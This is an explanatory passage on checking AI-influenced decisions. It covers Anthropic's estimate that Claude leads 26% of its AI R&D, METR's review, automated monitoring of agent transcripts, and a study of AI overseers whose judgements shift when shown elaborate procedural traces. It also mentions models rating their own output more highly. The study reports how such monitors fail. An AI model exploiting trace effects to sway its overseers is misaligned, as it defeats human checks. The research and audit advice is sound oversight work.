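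Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal documents and concluded that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was at AL5.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating, that no standard method exists, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. If the same model rated both months, a consistent bias would shift both figures in the same direction, so the rise is probably more reliable than either figure. People could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of the same documents without seeing the model's scores.

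The index's levels also describe who does the work, while an inspector wants to know who made the decisions. "A person supervises" covers both a researcher who examines every result and one who approves them unread. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, says the worry about the step from "collaborates" to "leads" is that AI would make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But a researcher who chooses the question and types one sentence may have made the most important decision in an AL4 project, and a researcher who directs every step of an AL3 project may take all her ideas about what to try next from Claude.

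METR's outside assessment partly supports this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remained in control of the process, and much of the acceleration came from them using AI as a research assistant. That is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work.

Work records have an advantage over asking people. In the informal polls and interviews that METR used, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Over the previous year, the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Both figures can be right, because one person's output and a company's overall progress are different quantities, but nobody could have inferred the second figure from the first. METR's *Updated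 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. An inspector should be just as cautious with a questionnaire in which managers say how carefully they review the AI's recommendations.

### AI systems as readers of the files

People can read 246 files, but an inspector who wants to compare every letter in an archive with its supporting documents will probably use an AI. Anthropic already relies on automated systems to monitor its own AI agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August 2026, and that one monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

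That may be a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour. In an inspection, though, it would repeat the problem the inspector is investigating, because software would decide which files she never sees. She would have to read a random sample of the files the AI had cleared and check some of the problems it reported against the documents. Otherwise, her own report would approve the AI's conclusions without a real review.

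The reliability of such readers is only partly known. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models act as overseers that accept or reject another assistant's recommendation. In one of the 19 tasks, the user wants a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets all three criteria or one that is too expensive. The overseer sees extracts from customer reviews, which always include one that exposes the mistake.

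The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the *procedural trace*, an account of the steps the assistant claims to have taken. Each overseer judged every recommendation without a trace and with three traces, which ranged from a four-step summary to a long account in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked the criterion in question. Across 4,551 judgements, the overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the trace, but they rejected more of the good ones when they saw a trace.

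| Overseer | Good recommendations rejected, no trace | Good recommendations rejected, most elaborate trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |
| All five | 39% | 60% |

These figures come from the version in which the reviews did not name the restaurant they described. Adding the names reduced false rejections sharply, for example from 96% to 65% for Qwen under the most elaborate trace. Even with the names, elaborate traces still increased false rejections by the three overseers other than Claude. Qwen's stated confidence averaged about 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it rightly accepted one, so it did not help identify the false rejections.

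A rejection without a trace had a likelihood ratio of about 0.99 / 0.39 = 2.5, and a rejection with the most elaborate trace had a ratio of only about 1.7. Rejections were therefore weak evidence. Acceptances were much more informative, because the readers accepted hardly any bad recommendations. If AI readers of decision records behaved the same way, an inspector could use them to clear files and have people examine the rest.

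That condition is very uncertain. Chen and colleagues tested whether an AI could spot a wrong restaurant recommendation when the decisive evidence was always in view. In a file that someone approved without reading, the decisive evidence may be that something is missing, which an AI reader could overlook. The accounts in the study also came from templates that imitate an AI assistant. Nobody has shown that a manager's note saying "I checked all three bank statements" would have the same effect. If it did, the managers who documented their work most fully would be falsely accused most often.

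The inspector can reduce the risk by giving the AI narrower jobs. If she asks it to list every fact in the refusal letter and the document each came from, she can check the answer in minutes, which she can't do if she asks "Did the manager decide this case?" Each document should carry its case name and source. She should also avoid the model that wrote the council's recommendations, because Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models tended to rate their own output more highly.

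If she wants a verdict from the AI, she can first test it on files whose history she knows. She could watch managers work through fifty cases properly, have them approve another fifty without reading them, with those approvals blocked from taking effect, and give the AI all one hundred records. Comparing the shares it flags in the two groups gives the likelihood ratio for its verdict in that office, though managers who know she is watching may leave fuller records than usual.
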